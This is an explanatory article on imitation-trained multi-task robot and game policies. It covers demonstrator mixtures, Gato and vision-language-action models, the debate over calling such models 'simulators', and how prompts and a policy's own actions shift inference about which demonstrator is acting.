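# Imitation-trained multi-task policies as simulators of many demonstrators

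## What is a policy trained to imitate many demonstrators?

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. A policy for a robot arm may turn camera images and joint angles into motor commands, and one for a video game turns the picture on the screen into button presses. The rule is now usually a neural network. Often the network outputs a probability for each possible action, and the policy samples an action from those probabilities.

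Engineers have two main ways to train a policy. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network acts, a program scores the outcome with a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In imitation training, or behaviour cloning, engineers collect trajectories, each a recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt at a task, and adjust the network until it predicts the recorded actions well. The network need not act while it learns. A trajectory's demonstrator is whoever produced it, such as another AI agent or a person steering a robot by remote control.

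One network can learn from many demonstrators, who may differ in skill, habits and goals. It then needs a prompt, which is everything besides the current observation that specifies what the policy should do or how, such as a written instruction, an example trajectory, a picture of the goal or a skill label. Some people who study language models describe a network trained on many authors as a simulator, which has no aims of its own and continues the behaviour of whichever author the prompt suggests. Control policies can be described the same way. How well the description fits them depends on what imitation training optimises and what the prompts in the training data represented.

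### The imitation loss

Training needs a number that measures how badly the network predicts. This number is the loss. Write θ for the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), o for a recorded observation, c for the prompt and a for the action that the demonstrator took. The imitation loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded action, summed over every recorded step:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(o,\,c,\,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, c)$$

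A recorded action adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gave it probability 0.9, about 0.7 at probability 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01, so confident wrong predictions add the most. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) gives the same rule without the prompt, as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise. The formula has no term for success, so a recorded fumble counts as much as a recorded clean grasp unless someone removes the fumble from the data or labels it.

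After training, the engineer must choose how to pick actions from the predicted probabilities. The usual method is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and then rescale them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the network gives 60% to "left" and 40% to "right", a temperature of 0.5 moves "left" to 69% and a temperature of 0.1 moves it to 98%. Near 0, the policy almost always takes the most probable action.

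### Why several demonstrators turn into a mixture

Imitation is straightforward when the observation determines the action, as in lane-keeping, where the camera image shows the road and drivers steer along it. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, point out that this fails at intersections. The camera image doesn't show whether the driver is about to turn left, turn right or go straight, because that depends on where the driver wants to go. They quote the driving researcher Pomerleau, whose early network could output two very different directions at a fork, making the steering swing back and forth between them.

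The loss settles what a network learns in such a case. At any given observation, the average loss splits into two parts. One is the randomness in the recorded actions themselves, which no network can reduce. The other measures the gap between the recorded frequencies and the predicted probabilities, and it reaches zero only when the two match. Training therefore pulls the network towards the frequencies in the data. If the data came from several demonstrators and nothing in the input tells them apart, those frequencies are the demonstrators' mixture:

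$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid o) = \sum_i p(i \mid o)\, \pi_i(a \mid o)$$

Here π with the index i is the policy of demonstrator i, and p(i | o) is the probability that demonstrator i is acting, given the observation o. Zhan and colleagues give this formula for data that don't identify the demonstrators. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) treats the special case in which every demonstrator has equal weight. Its result is exact only with unlimited data and a network that can fit any function; a real network approximates it.

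Suppose one driver turns left at a certain junction nine times in ten and another driver one time in ten. With equal amounts of data from both, the clone turns left half the time, which neither driver does. If the first driver supplied three quarters of the recordings at that junction, the clone turns left 70% of the time. Training with other losses can give worse results. Codevilla and colleagues trained on the squared error of a steering angle, which is lowest when the policy predicts the mean angle. The mean of a left turn and a right turn is straight ahead, which would steer the car between the two roads and into any obstacle there.

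A clone that sees only the current observation draws from the mixture again at every step, rather than picking one demonstrator at random and following that one to the end. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes how the same weighted average then governs the clone's moves from one state to the next. A single run can therefore begin along one demonstrator's route and continue along another's.

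The experiment by Zhan and colleagues shows how much harm this can do. On a 10 × 10 grid, an agent lost one point for each step it took towards a goal in the corner. The researchers trained two agents together to reach the goal reasonably fast while making any clone of the pair slow. The pair averaged −15.27 points, and a clone trained on a million of their steps averaged −45.18. The best possible policy scores −9. Ordinary demonstrators do not work together to make their imitator fail, so this is a worst case, but it shows that a clone can be far worse than every policy it copies.

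The remedy is to add the missing information to the input. Codevilla and colleagues recorded the driver's intention at each step as a command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", and trained the network on observations, commands and actions together. At test time, a passenger or route planner supplies the command, which only needs enough detail to narrow down the action. They noticed that a network could ignore the command when it was just another input, so they built a second version with a separate output branch for each command. Prompts of any kind can be ignored in this way, because using a prompt lowers the loss only as far as it improves the prediction of the recorded action.

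Recent history can partly replace a prompt. A network that has the last few minutes of driving in its input may infer where the driver is heading, and Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) note in *Shaking the foundations* that such predictions improve quickly while an expert is driving. The inference goes wrong when the network's own actions enter the history. In their smallest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A network trained without that knowledge can only open a box at random. But the opened box held the prize in every recording, so once the network's own choice is in its input, it predicts a prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, in which the network treats its own random guess as the choice of someone who knew where the prize was.

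### Gato, an early generalist

The first well-known attempt to do all this at scale was DeepMind's Gato. Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained it on 604 tasks, nearly all of them control tasks (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). With one set of weights, it played Atari games, made simulated bodies walk, stacked blocks with a real robot arm, captioned images and held a rudimentary conversation. They kept it to about 1.2 billion parameters so that it could run fast enough to control a robot. Gato is small and weak by 2026 standards, but its design is simple and its training data are unusually well documented.

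Gato is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It works on sequences of tokens, which are whole numbers drawn from a fixed list, so Reed and colleagues had to convert all the data into tokens. For text, they used a standard scheme that maps pieces of words to 32,000 numbers. Button presses are already whole numbers. For joint angles and motor commands, they squeezed each value into the range from −1 to 1 and sorted it into one of 1,024 bins. They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A trajectory then becomes one long sequence, with the tokens of the first observation followed by a separator, the tokens of the first action, the second observation, and so on.

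The loss is the imitation loss from above, applied token by token, with a mask m that is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{l} m(l)\, \log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{l-1})$$

Gato receives images and joint readings as input, but it was trained to predict only text and action tokens. So it learned what demonstrators do, with no direct training in how the world responds. In use, it outputs the tokens of an action one at a time. A program decodes them and sends the action to the game or robot, and the new observation is added to the end of the sequence.

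Gato's demonstrators were mostly other networks. For each Atari game, the team trained one RL agent and recorded about 20,000 of its episodes (complete attempts). For the three-dimensional mazes of DeepMind Lab, they trained a single agent on 18 levels and recorded it on those and 237 others. The demonstrator for the grid puzzles in the BabyAI benchmark was a scripted program that had access to information Gato never received. For one set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the recorded agent had itself learned from human demonstrations, so that data reflects human behavior only indirectly.

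Reed and colleagues recorded many of these agents while they were still learning, so the data included poor play from early in training. To remove those episodes, they filtered by return, the total reward collected in an episode. They defined the expert return as the agent's highest average return over a window of up to 1,000 consecutive episodes, and kept episodes that reached at least 80% of it. The imitation loss does not measure success, so this filter introduced the preference for good play.

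In each training batch, a quarter of the sequences began with a prompt taken from another episode by the same source agent on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, so they showed the finished task and served as a kind of goal. The other half came from random points in the episode. At test time, the team by default prompted Gato with a successful demonstration, normally the demonstration's first 1,024 tokens, which was the most Gato could process at once.

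Such a prompt could in principle identify both the task and the demonstrator performing it. Its stated purpose was to identify the task, since several tasks can share the same body and the same kind of picture. Reed and colleagues also cite the self-delusion problem, because without a prompt a few randomly drawn actions might set Gato to work on the wrong task. In most of the data, the same-agent rule could not teach the network to recognise individual demonstrators, because the typical task had only one agent behind it and identifying the task also identified the demonstrator. In DeepMind Lab a single agent had played every level, so the prompt could distinguish only levels. The main exception is a set of simulated walkers, where the team trained an agent for each body from 30 different random starting points. This produced 30 demonstrators of the same task, but the paper does not make clear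 whether each counted as a separate source agent.

The prompts also had less effect than their design suggests. A single image can take up more than a hundred tokens, so in some environments only a few moments of a demonstration fitted into the input. Reed and colleagues got very similar results with several prompt structures. In early tests on new environments, prompting gave no significant gain over using no prompt. On the real robot arm, they cut the context length to 1 to save time, which left no room for a demonstration.

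Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 tasks, and after further training on block stacking it outperformed the agent that had supplied the demonstrations. This is good evidence that one imitation-trained network can learn hundreds of behaviours. Gato provides little evidence about whether a prompt can single out one of several demonstrators who do the same task, because its training data rarely included more than one demonstrator per task.

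### Vision-language-action models

Gato's successors in robotics are vision-language-action models (VLAs). These policies are built on a model that already handles images and text, and they turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the first VLA to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. RT-2 took a camera image and a request, such as moving a can of cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift, and output a string of eight numbers that encoded where to move the gripper, how to turn it and how far to open it. It then repeated the process with a new image. To produce training data, people had steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 attempts at kitchen tasks over 17 months.

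In 2026 the VLA is the standard design. DeepMind builds them too, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented its latest in November. Recent VLAs fold clothes, insert connectors, set tables and make coffee, according to *HuGe* (2026), a study of humanoid robots. Their training data combine human remote control with runs that robots made on their own, including failed ones, and with video filmed from the viewpoint of people doing tasks by hand. Such video contains no robot actions, so *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) estimated them from the pictures, and added 1,480 hours of human footage to 4,530 hours of robot and simulation data. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes a trend towards learning mainly from human video, with a small amount of robot data added, though in *Qwen-VLA* (2026) human video still made up only 6% of the pretraining mixture. In data like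 these, the instruction does not identify the demonstrator. Many people and several earlier robot policies may all have folded shirts under the instruction "fold the shirt", some quickly and some badly. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, warn that naive training on such data averages the different ways of doing a task.

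## What does it mean to call such a policy a simulator?

A network that has learned to fold shirts from a hundred people has no obvious style of its own, and it is unclear whose aims its behaviour expresses. Users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had already encountered this problem with text. GPT-3 would plan the logistics of a smuggling run if the prompt described a smuggler, then abandon the plan if the next prompt described someone else. In 2022 janus, a pseudonymous writer then at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed a way of thinking about such models in the essay *Simulators*.

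### The rule and what it animates

GPT-3 takes a piece of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To produce a page of writing, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network on the longer text. Janus separates two things that people call "GPT". The first is the simulator, which is the network itself, a fixed rule for getting from the text so far to the next token. The second is the simulacra, which are whatever appears when the rule runs repeatedly, such as a character who makes plans. For a policy, the simulacrum that matters is the simulated demonstrator, the pattern of behaviour that the policy produces when given a particular prompt.

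The essay's main analogy compares GPT to the laws of physics. The same laws govern students who pass an exam and students who fail it, so a failing grade is a fact about the student rather than the laws. Janus thinks people overlook this distinction when they treat GPT's test score as a fact about the network, since the score applies only to one prompt and the process it started. As evidence, janus cites a result in which GPT-3's accuracy at sorting lists rose by 400% when the prompt presented the task as Python code.

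In an agent such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the policy is the player, and reinforcement learning trained it to win. Janus wanted a category for models in which the policy and the player are distinct.

The definition covers any model that learns by predicting one part of a dataset from another, whatever its architecture or data (janus's examples of data include pixels and game states). A stricter version also requires a loss that is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Gato's imitation loss meets this requirement, so Gato still qualifies. The stricter version excludes a policy that minimises the squared error of a steering angle, because such a policy learns only the average angle.

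Janus draws from this a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. Janus assumes that the agents are predictable. The name alludes to the older orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals can occur in any combination. Suppose the recordings contain one robot that builds towers of blocks and another that knocks them down. Predicting either robot better lowers the loss, regardless of whether the blocks end up stacked. Better prediction also need not improve performance. If a demonstrator misses one grasp in five, a policy that predicts it perfectly will also miss one in five. The thesis describes what is possible in principle, but what a particular network can simulate depends on its training data. Gato, for example, had few examples of poor play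 to learn from because Reed and colleagues had filtered most of them out of its data.

### The argument from training

Janus bases the claim that the network has no aims of its own on how prediction training works. The network receives a recorded context, outputs probabilities, and is scored on the probability it gave the recorded next token. The next context also comes from the recording, whatever the network predicted. Nobody samples from the network during training, so its outputs have no consequences that the loss could reward.

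The difference shows in the formulas. The imitation loss is a sum over recorded steps, and the weights θ have no influence on which steps those are. Reinforcement learning maximises an average over trajectories that the policy itself produces:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\xi)\right]$$

Here ξ is a trajectory and R is its return. Changing θ changes which trajectories occur as well as how well the policy does on them, so training can favour a policy that steers towards situations where reward is easy to get. For example, a driving policy rewarded for avoiding scrapes could learn to drive past every tight parking space. A policy trained to imitate a driver has to predict the parallel parking as well as the motorway driving, because both are in the recordings.

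Janus gives a real example of such avoidance from image generation. In a generative adversarial network, one network generates pictures and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. A generator trained on anime characters always drew them with their hands hidden. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator could leave them out because the second network judged only the pictures it was given. Both kinds of training aim at realistic output, but only the generator could improve its score by avoiding the hard cases.

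Janus rejects the idea that GPT is an agent whose only aim is to predict text, or to play roles, as well as possible. Such an agent would benefit from making its input more predictable or preventing its own shutdown, but prediction training rewards neither. Nor does it reward controlling the prompt, since the network never writes its own prompts during training.

This is a good argument about incentives, but it does not prove that no aims arise. A network could acquire tendencies that training never rewarded, and janus lists that possibility among the open questions. A network without the incentive may also still need to look ahead. For example, predicting a chess player's next move may require working out the player's plan. In a transformer, training also shapes the intermediate results at early tokens so that they help with later predictions in the same sequence. This affects how the network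 computes its predictions, but doesn't change the recording it has to predict.

The argument also depends on the recordings being fixed, but many VLAs now learn partly from runs that earlier policies performed on their own. If engineers keep mainly the successful runs, outcomes influence what the next network learns, even though the loss is still the imitation loss.

### Why "behaviour cloning" seemed too narrow

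GPT's training is technically behaviour cloning, as janus acknowledges, but the name suggested copying a single operator, which is how engineers had mostly used it. The term can be broadened to cover a population of operators from which the prompt selects, which is roughly how the mixture formula treats a policy, but janus thinks this broader sense still misses much of what GPT does.

The biggest omission is the network's ability to recombine what it has learned. Most prompts that produce coherent behaviour from GPT never occur in its training data. Words can be combined to describe people and situations that nobody has recorded, and a network that has learned how words combine can continue those descriptions too. In janus's example, a smuggler has to move a bucket of glowing radioactive material through a region where four borders meet. No author had written that story, but GPT-3 still generated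 a continuation that identified whom to contact and whom to bribe.

The prompt also changes as the policy generates text, because each sampled token is added to the input for the next one. Since the prompt selects the character, a story can drop one character and take up another without any change in the network. Janus also objects to the assumption that a clone can never do better than its demonstrators, and offers the Decision Transformer, a policy that takes the desired return as its prompt, as a counterexample, though critics dispute it.

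### From text to control

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (Bloom, 2023) applies the idea of a simulator to control policies. Bloom writes that Gato is not an agent, "not unless GPT4 is", and should be called a "Generalist Agent Simulator". The argument is that the two models are alike. Both are transformers that learn to predict the next token of recorded sequences, engineers can train both further to make them more useful, and using either one depends on steering it. Bloom then trained a small policy of the same type to study its internals.

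Parity means that Gato and a language model trained only to predict should either both be called simulators or both not, but it doesn't settle which. The parity holds as far as training goes, because Gato learned both text and motor commands from fixed recordings with one loss. The argument from incentives therefore applies to its motor commands as fully as to its words. In both models, the prompt supplies information about whose behaviour comes next.

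What happens when the network runs is different. Write c for the prompt and h for everything that has happened up to and including the current observation. Leaving aside the first observation, the probability of a whole trajectory is

$$p(\xi \mid c) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, c)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The policy supplies the first factor, the probability of each action. The second factor, which describes what the action leads to, comes from the world or the game. In a written story, the network supplies both. Bloom notes in a footnote that policies like these usually produce only actions, and that a network that also predicted states and rewards, as the Decision Transformer's designers originally intended, would have been a simulator without the qualifier "agent".

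If GPT writes that a character opened a door, the door is open in the story, but a robot policy can output the motion of opening a door and then receive an image of a closed one, with the gripper somewhere no demonstrator ever put it. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes adapting an image-and-text model to control robots, video games and computer interfaces. Imitation training produced a capable policy, but the data lacked diversity and the policy was rarely robust to mistakes.

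Using a predictor to choose actions creates a subtler problem, which *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) analyzes in terms of simulators. Ortega and colleagues had shown that a network can treat its own guess as an expert's knowledge, as in the example of the box that might hold a frog. Douglas and colleagues found a similar error about who is acting.

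In one example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds of a card game. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and an opening diamond followed by a heart in either later round loses. A network is trained on players who choose at random, then prompted with the information that the game ended in a win. Among the random players, a quarter of those who opened with a diamond won, against half of those who opened with a heart, so two thirds of the winners opened with a heart. The network therefore opens with a heart two thirds of the time and wins two thirds of its games. It could win every game by opening with a diamond, because the same prompt would then make it play diamonds to the end. Its opening move instead suits the players in the data, who usually followed an opening diamond with a losing heart.

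Douglas and colleagues trained Decision Transformers on simple games and found both confusions. Retraining the networks on their own outputs helped, but more data of the same kind would not have, because the networks had already predicted their data correctly. So a policy can be an excellent simulator in janus's sense and still act badly for reasons unrelated to the skill of the demonstrator it simulates.

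The data are also narrower than text. In 2025, *Making Universal Policies Universal* still described Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of sequential decision tasks, but most of those tasks had only one demonstrator.

Control policies also give users less freedom than language models to describe a new character in the prompt. A user can ask GPT to write as someone nobody has met. Gato's usual prompt is a stretch of recorded trajectory, which exists only for behaviour that someone has already carried out. A VLA's written instructions are freer, but they mostly recombine objects and tasks. They rarely describe a new sort of demonstrator, as a story prompt can with "a surgeon who has not slept". Janus's case for the word "simulator" relied heavily on recombination, so it is weaker for control than for text. If a policy has only one demonstrator per task, calling it a "simulator"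 adds little to calling it a "multi-task clone".

### Predictor or simulator?

The AI alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known objection to the word "simulator" in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He was answering people who held that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the humans who wrote it. He argued that predicting text can be harder than producing it. For example, someone can write a large number followed by its two prime factors by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that predicts the text from left to right meets the product first and has to factor it. Similarly, some sentences took hours to write, but the network has to predict each word in one pass. An actress playing a person must work out which mistakes that person would make, and getting them right does not make her as error-prone as the person she plays.

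Control data contain the same asymmetry. The scripted program that solved BabyAI puzzles for Gato's training data had information that Gato lacked. If the program heads straight for an object outside Gato's view, Gato can predict the move well only by inferring the object's location, which the program never had to infer.

Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs are neither imitators nor simulators. His examples show that prediction can demand abilities the predicted agent lacks, so that agent's ability is not a ceiling. But they don't show how a trained network works. Several commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that the examples describe the training task, while the title describes the model. A loss that would reward factoring doesn't necessarily produce a network that can factor, and Yudkowsky grants that GPT won't manage it when the primes are large. In the same discussion,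 he restated his target as the belief in a human ceiling. The blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly distinguishes the task that trained a system from the level at which the system works, and adds that by the same standard people are predictors of their own sense data. This distinction also limits janus's argument, because a network trained on an objective without goals may still have goals.

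Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised two narrower complaints in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (2023). The first is that "simulation" suggests one particular agent in one particular world. By Greenblatt's estimate, a language model given a news item about the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub assigned about a 90% probability to its coming from the satirical newspaper The Onion. The model presumably could not identify which of the paper's writers was responsible, so its next word reflected a mixture of all of them. One commenter replied that they had never pictured a single simulation, and took the word to mean a distribution over possible worlds that narrows as the prompt supplies more information. Greenblatt accepted that reading of the essay but maintained that people don't normally use the word that way.

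The other objection, that a network can predict very well and still generate badly, matters more for robots. Greenblatt imagines changing a good language model so that it gives 1% probability at every step to a token that never occurs in the data. This raises the loss by −log 0.99, only about 0.01 per token, but the chance of generating 1,000 tokens without drawing that one is 0.99 to the power 1,000, about 0.00004. Once the token has appeared, the model could do anything, because the data never contains that situation and so the loss doesn't measure what the model does in it. Similarly, a robot policy that chooses ten actions a second, with a 1% chance at each step of a movement no demonstrator would make, will almost certainly make such a movement within 100 seconds. The objection wouldn't apply to a perfect predictor, whose output would match the data exactly, but no real network predicts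 perfectly.

Defenders of the essay answer that "simulation" describes the rollout, the sequence produced when a program samples from the network step by step, and not the network's inner workings. According to one reply under Yudkowsky's post, the model learns how text tends to develop and steps it forward, without simulating people in detail. DeepMind's GraphCast similarly learned from past weather how the weather tends to change, and it forecasts without computing the physics of the air cell by cell. On this reading, the primes and the actress don't count against the essay, because the network may use any method to produce the next step. Janus has since taken the same position, describing the essay's content as mostly obvious and uncontroversial.

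The reply meets the objection but makes the claim much weaker. Critics asked what the weaker claim still rules out, since AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, also steps a game forward move by move. A defender answered that if AlphaZero receives the first twenty moves of a game by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, it will not continue like Carlsen, because it looks for the strongest move regardless of who played the earlier ones. A good enough predictor of recorded games would continue in Carlsen's style, and in a beginner's style after a beginner's opening. The same test works on a robot policy, which can be shown a few seconds of one operator's driving to see whether it continues like that operator or like the average of all the operators.

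## How does a prompt pick out a demonstrator?

A policy prompted with a few seconds of one operator's driving should drive more like that operator and less like the others. If the policy is an ideal imitator, meaning that it predicts its training data perfectly, probability theory determines the exact size of this shift. The calculation can mislead once the policy starts to act, because its own actions become part of the record it uses to infer who is driving.

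### Weighing the demonstrators

In the earlier mixture formula, each demonstrator's weight depended only on the current observation. A policy that also has a prompt c and the history h can use all of it:

$$\pi(a \mid h, c) = \sum_i p(i \mid h, c)\, \pi_i(a \mid h)$$

The probability of an action is the sum of each demonstrator's probability of taking it, weighted by the probability that this demonstrator is the one acting. Ortega and colleagues derive the same kind of sum, with the task or the expert's intention as the unknown.

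Bayes' rule gives the weights. Suppose the prompt is an example trajectory and the world responds in the same way whoever is acting. The world's responses then cancel out, and only the actions matter:

$$p(i \mid h, c) \propto p(i) \prod_t \pi_i(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Each demonstrator's weight is proportional to their share of the training data, p(i), times the probability that they would have taken each action in the prompt and the history. The weights add up to 1.

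Suppose two drivers each supplied half the recordings, and at the same kind of junction driver A turns left with probability 0.9 and driver B with probability 0.2. Without a prompt, the imitator turns left with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the prompt shows two left turns, which A would produce with probability 0.81 and B with probability 0.04, the weight on A rises to 0.81/0.85, or about 0.95. The probability of another left turn is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.87. This is slightly below A's own 0.9 because B still has about 5% of the weight.

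Every left turn multiplies the odds on A by 4.5 and every right turn divides them by 8, so a prompt with one of each favours B. The odds also depend on each demonstrator's share of the recordings. If B had supplied nine tenths of them, two left turns would raise the probability of A only to 69%. Demonstrators with similar habits are much harder to tell apart. If A turned left 60% of the time and B 50%, it would take about 150 of A's turns to raise the probability of A to 95%, compared with two or three for the original pair.

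A network can produce these probabilities without containing anything like a list of demonstrators. But it will learn to use the prompt this way only if, in training, the prompt and the continuation usually came from the same demonstrator. If engineers paired them at random, the prompt would carry no information about which demonstrator produced the continuation.

### What each kind of prompt reveals

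A prompt changes the weights on demonstrators only if it accompanies some demonstrators' recordings more often than others'. The instruction "fold the shirt" rules out people who only washed dishes but leaves the relative weights of those who folded shirts unchanged. More detailed instructions help when demonstrators differ in ways that annotators wrote down. Ai and colleagues add a description of the next step, such as "open the fridge door", but point out that this still doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle.

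A goal image separates demonstrators by their results. It can show a neatly folded shirt, which is hard to describe in words, but it can't distinguish two people who fold differently and end up with the same shirt. Images of the near future show more of the method. Ai and colleagues took most of their real goal images from the next four seconds of the recording, so an image might show exactly where the gripper should hold the handle. The policy then mainly has to work out the movement between two pictures, and it matters little whose movement it was. When the robot is running, however, a separate image model draws the goal, so that model determines much of how the task is done.

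If every recording were labeled with its operator's name, a prompt naming one operator would put all the weight on that person. The labels in π0.7, Ai and colleagues' VLA, instead describe an episode's speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. Asking for quality 5 therefore selects a mixture of everyone who did well. A version trained without these labels did worse on every task in the comparison, especially in successes per hour.

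Engineers can also exaggerate a label's effect with classifier-free guidance, which compares the network's output with and without the label and pushes the action further in the direction of the difference. For the two drivers, this amounts to multiplying each action's probability under the label "A" by a power of the ratio between the labelled and unlabelled probabilities. With a power of 1.3, the lowest setting that Ai and colleagues list, the probability of a left turn rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The policy then turns right about one time in a hundred, although A did so one time in ten.

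An example trajectory can reveal habits that nobody thought to label, and each action in it adds evidence about the demonstrator. What the network learns from the trajectory depends on how engineers pair prompts with continuations in training. *JEDI* (2026) describes a policy that takes between 1 and 16 demonstrations as its prompt. In half the training examples the instruction is blank, so the network has to rely on the demonstrations, and in a fifth of them the prompt includes irrelevant demonstrations that it must learn to ignore. The prompt and the continuation come from different recordings of the same configuration and, where labels exist, of the same process, but they can come from different operators if several recorded that configuration. Gato's prompts came from the same agent as the continuation, but most of its tasks had only one agent, so recognising the task was enough to identify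 the agent. A trajectory could in principle separate demonstrators better than an instruction or a goal image, but only if recognising the demonstrator helps the network predict the continuation during training.

### When the policy's own actions become evidence

So far, every action in the calculation has come from a demonstrator. Once the policy acts, its own actions also enter the history, and a network trained only on recordings weighs them as it would a demonstrator's. Suppose the imitator of the two drivers starts without a prompt and randomly draws a left turn. The weight on A rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the probability of another left turn rises from 0.55 to 0.77, even though no demonstrator has acted.

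In this example the error does surprisingly little harm. The probability of a whole run of actions works out as

$$p(a_1, \ldots, a_T) = \sum_i p(i) \prod_t \pi_i(a_t)$$

which is the same as if someone had tossed a coin to choose a driver and then followed that driver to the end. Half the runs settle into A's habits and half into B's. The memoryless clone described earlier draws from the mixture afresh at every junction and never settles. This result holds at temperature 1. Near temperature 0, the policy turns left at the first junction and at every later one, so it never imitates B and turns left more often than A.

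The random choice does matter if the user wanted a particular driver. A prompt with a single right turn leaves A a weight of one ninth. About one run in eight then begins with two left turns, after which A has 72% of the weight. In the long run, one run in nine settles on A, matching A's weight after the prompt. A prompt with three right turns would reduce this to about one run in 500.

The problem is worse when the demonstrators had information about the world that the policy lacks. The hidden fact then affects both how the demonstrator behaves and what happens next, and the policy can settle on a wrong guess about it.

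### Conditioning and intervening

Ortega and colleagues trace the problem to the difference between observing an action and choosing it. Someone who sees a neighbour leave the house with an umbrella has evidence of rain, but gets none from taking an umbrella on the toss of a coin. In causal inference, the first case is called conditioning on the action and the second is called intervening. An intervention breaks the link between the action and its usual causes.

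The difference shows up as one factor in the calculation. Write z for the hidden fact and let the expert be a demonstrator who knows it. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, compare these two ways of estimating z:

$$p_{\text{cond}}(z \mid h) \propto p(z) \prod_t \pi_{\text{exp}}(a_t \mid o_t, z)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, z)$$

$$p_{\text{int}}(z \mid h) \propto p(z) \prod_t P(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, z)$$

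The first estimate treats every past action as the choice of an expert who knew z. This is correct for recordings of experts, and ordinary imitation training teaches the policy to estimate z this way. The second estimate uses only the environment's responses to the actions, which is correct when the policy chose those actions without knowing z.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the gap with a slot machine that has five levers. The best lever pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which lever is best, pulls it with probability 0.6 and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an imitator who doesn't know which lever is best picks lever 3 at random and wins nothing. The probability that lever 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. Under the first formula it rises to 33%, because the pull multiplies the odds on lever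 3 by six and the loss divides them only by three.

An imitator that uses the first formula can therefore become more likely to pull a lever that keeps losing. In one of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show, it pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although lever 1 was the best. In another it settled on lever 2, and in the third it happened to settle on lever 1. With the second formula, it tried several levers in each run and was mostly pulling lever 1 by the end. All these runs used the exact probabilities, so a larger network or more recordings wouldn't have helped.

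In a driving example from Vuorio and colleagues, people who have heard the weather forecast slow down for ice even when they can't see it. A policy cloned from these drivers but not given the forecast may set off at normal speed, and its own speed then counts as evidence that there is no ice. The effect is largest when experts behave very consistently and the world gives unclear feedback. It is also large when the hidden fact always affects the expert but only occasionally affects the world, as ice does on a mostly dry road. When observations quickly reveal the hidden fact, the two estimates nearly agree.

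In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied how often the expert pulled a wrong lever and how often the feedback was false. The imitator that counted only the feedback matched the expert whenever the feedback was at all informative. The one that also counted its own pulls succeeded at some settings, but at nearby ones it chose a random lever and stayed with it for 2,000 rounds. Such sharp boundaries make sense because each pull of a wrong lever adds evidence for that lever, while the feedback on average removes some, and the larger effect eventually dominates. Making the expert more careless helped this second imitator, since a careless expert's choice is weaker evidence.

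They call this repetition "latching", and say other researchers had reported it in the steering, braking and acceleration of cars driven by cloned networks. They then trained networks to control simulated running bodies. The expert knew the target speed, while the learner either saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, or was given the target partway through the run. A cloned network that received the last five steps did worse than one that received only the current step, even though the history contained useful clues about the target.

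### Removing the false evidence

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching, in which the network, rather than the expert, chooses the actions during training. At each step, an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done. The loss measures how well the network predicted the expert's choice, but the network's own action goes into the history. Because the network chose that action without access to the hidden fact, the action provides no evidence about the fact, and the network learns not to treat it as evidence.

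This requires an expert to be available throughout training, and recordings can't generally replace one. If the network turns left where the recording turns right, the recording doesn't show what the expert would have done after a left turn. Another recording that begins with a left turn may come from a situation where the hidden fact was different. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described imitation from recordings alone as an open problem that a larger dataset wouldn't solve.

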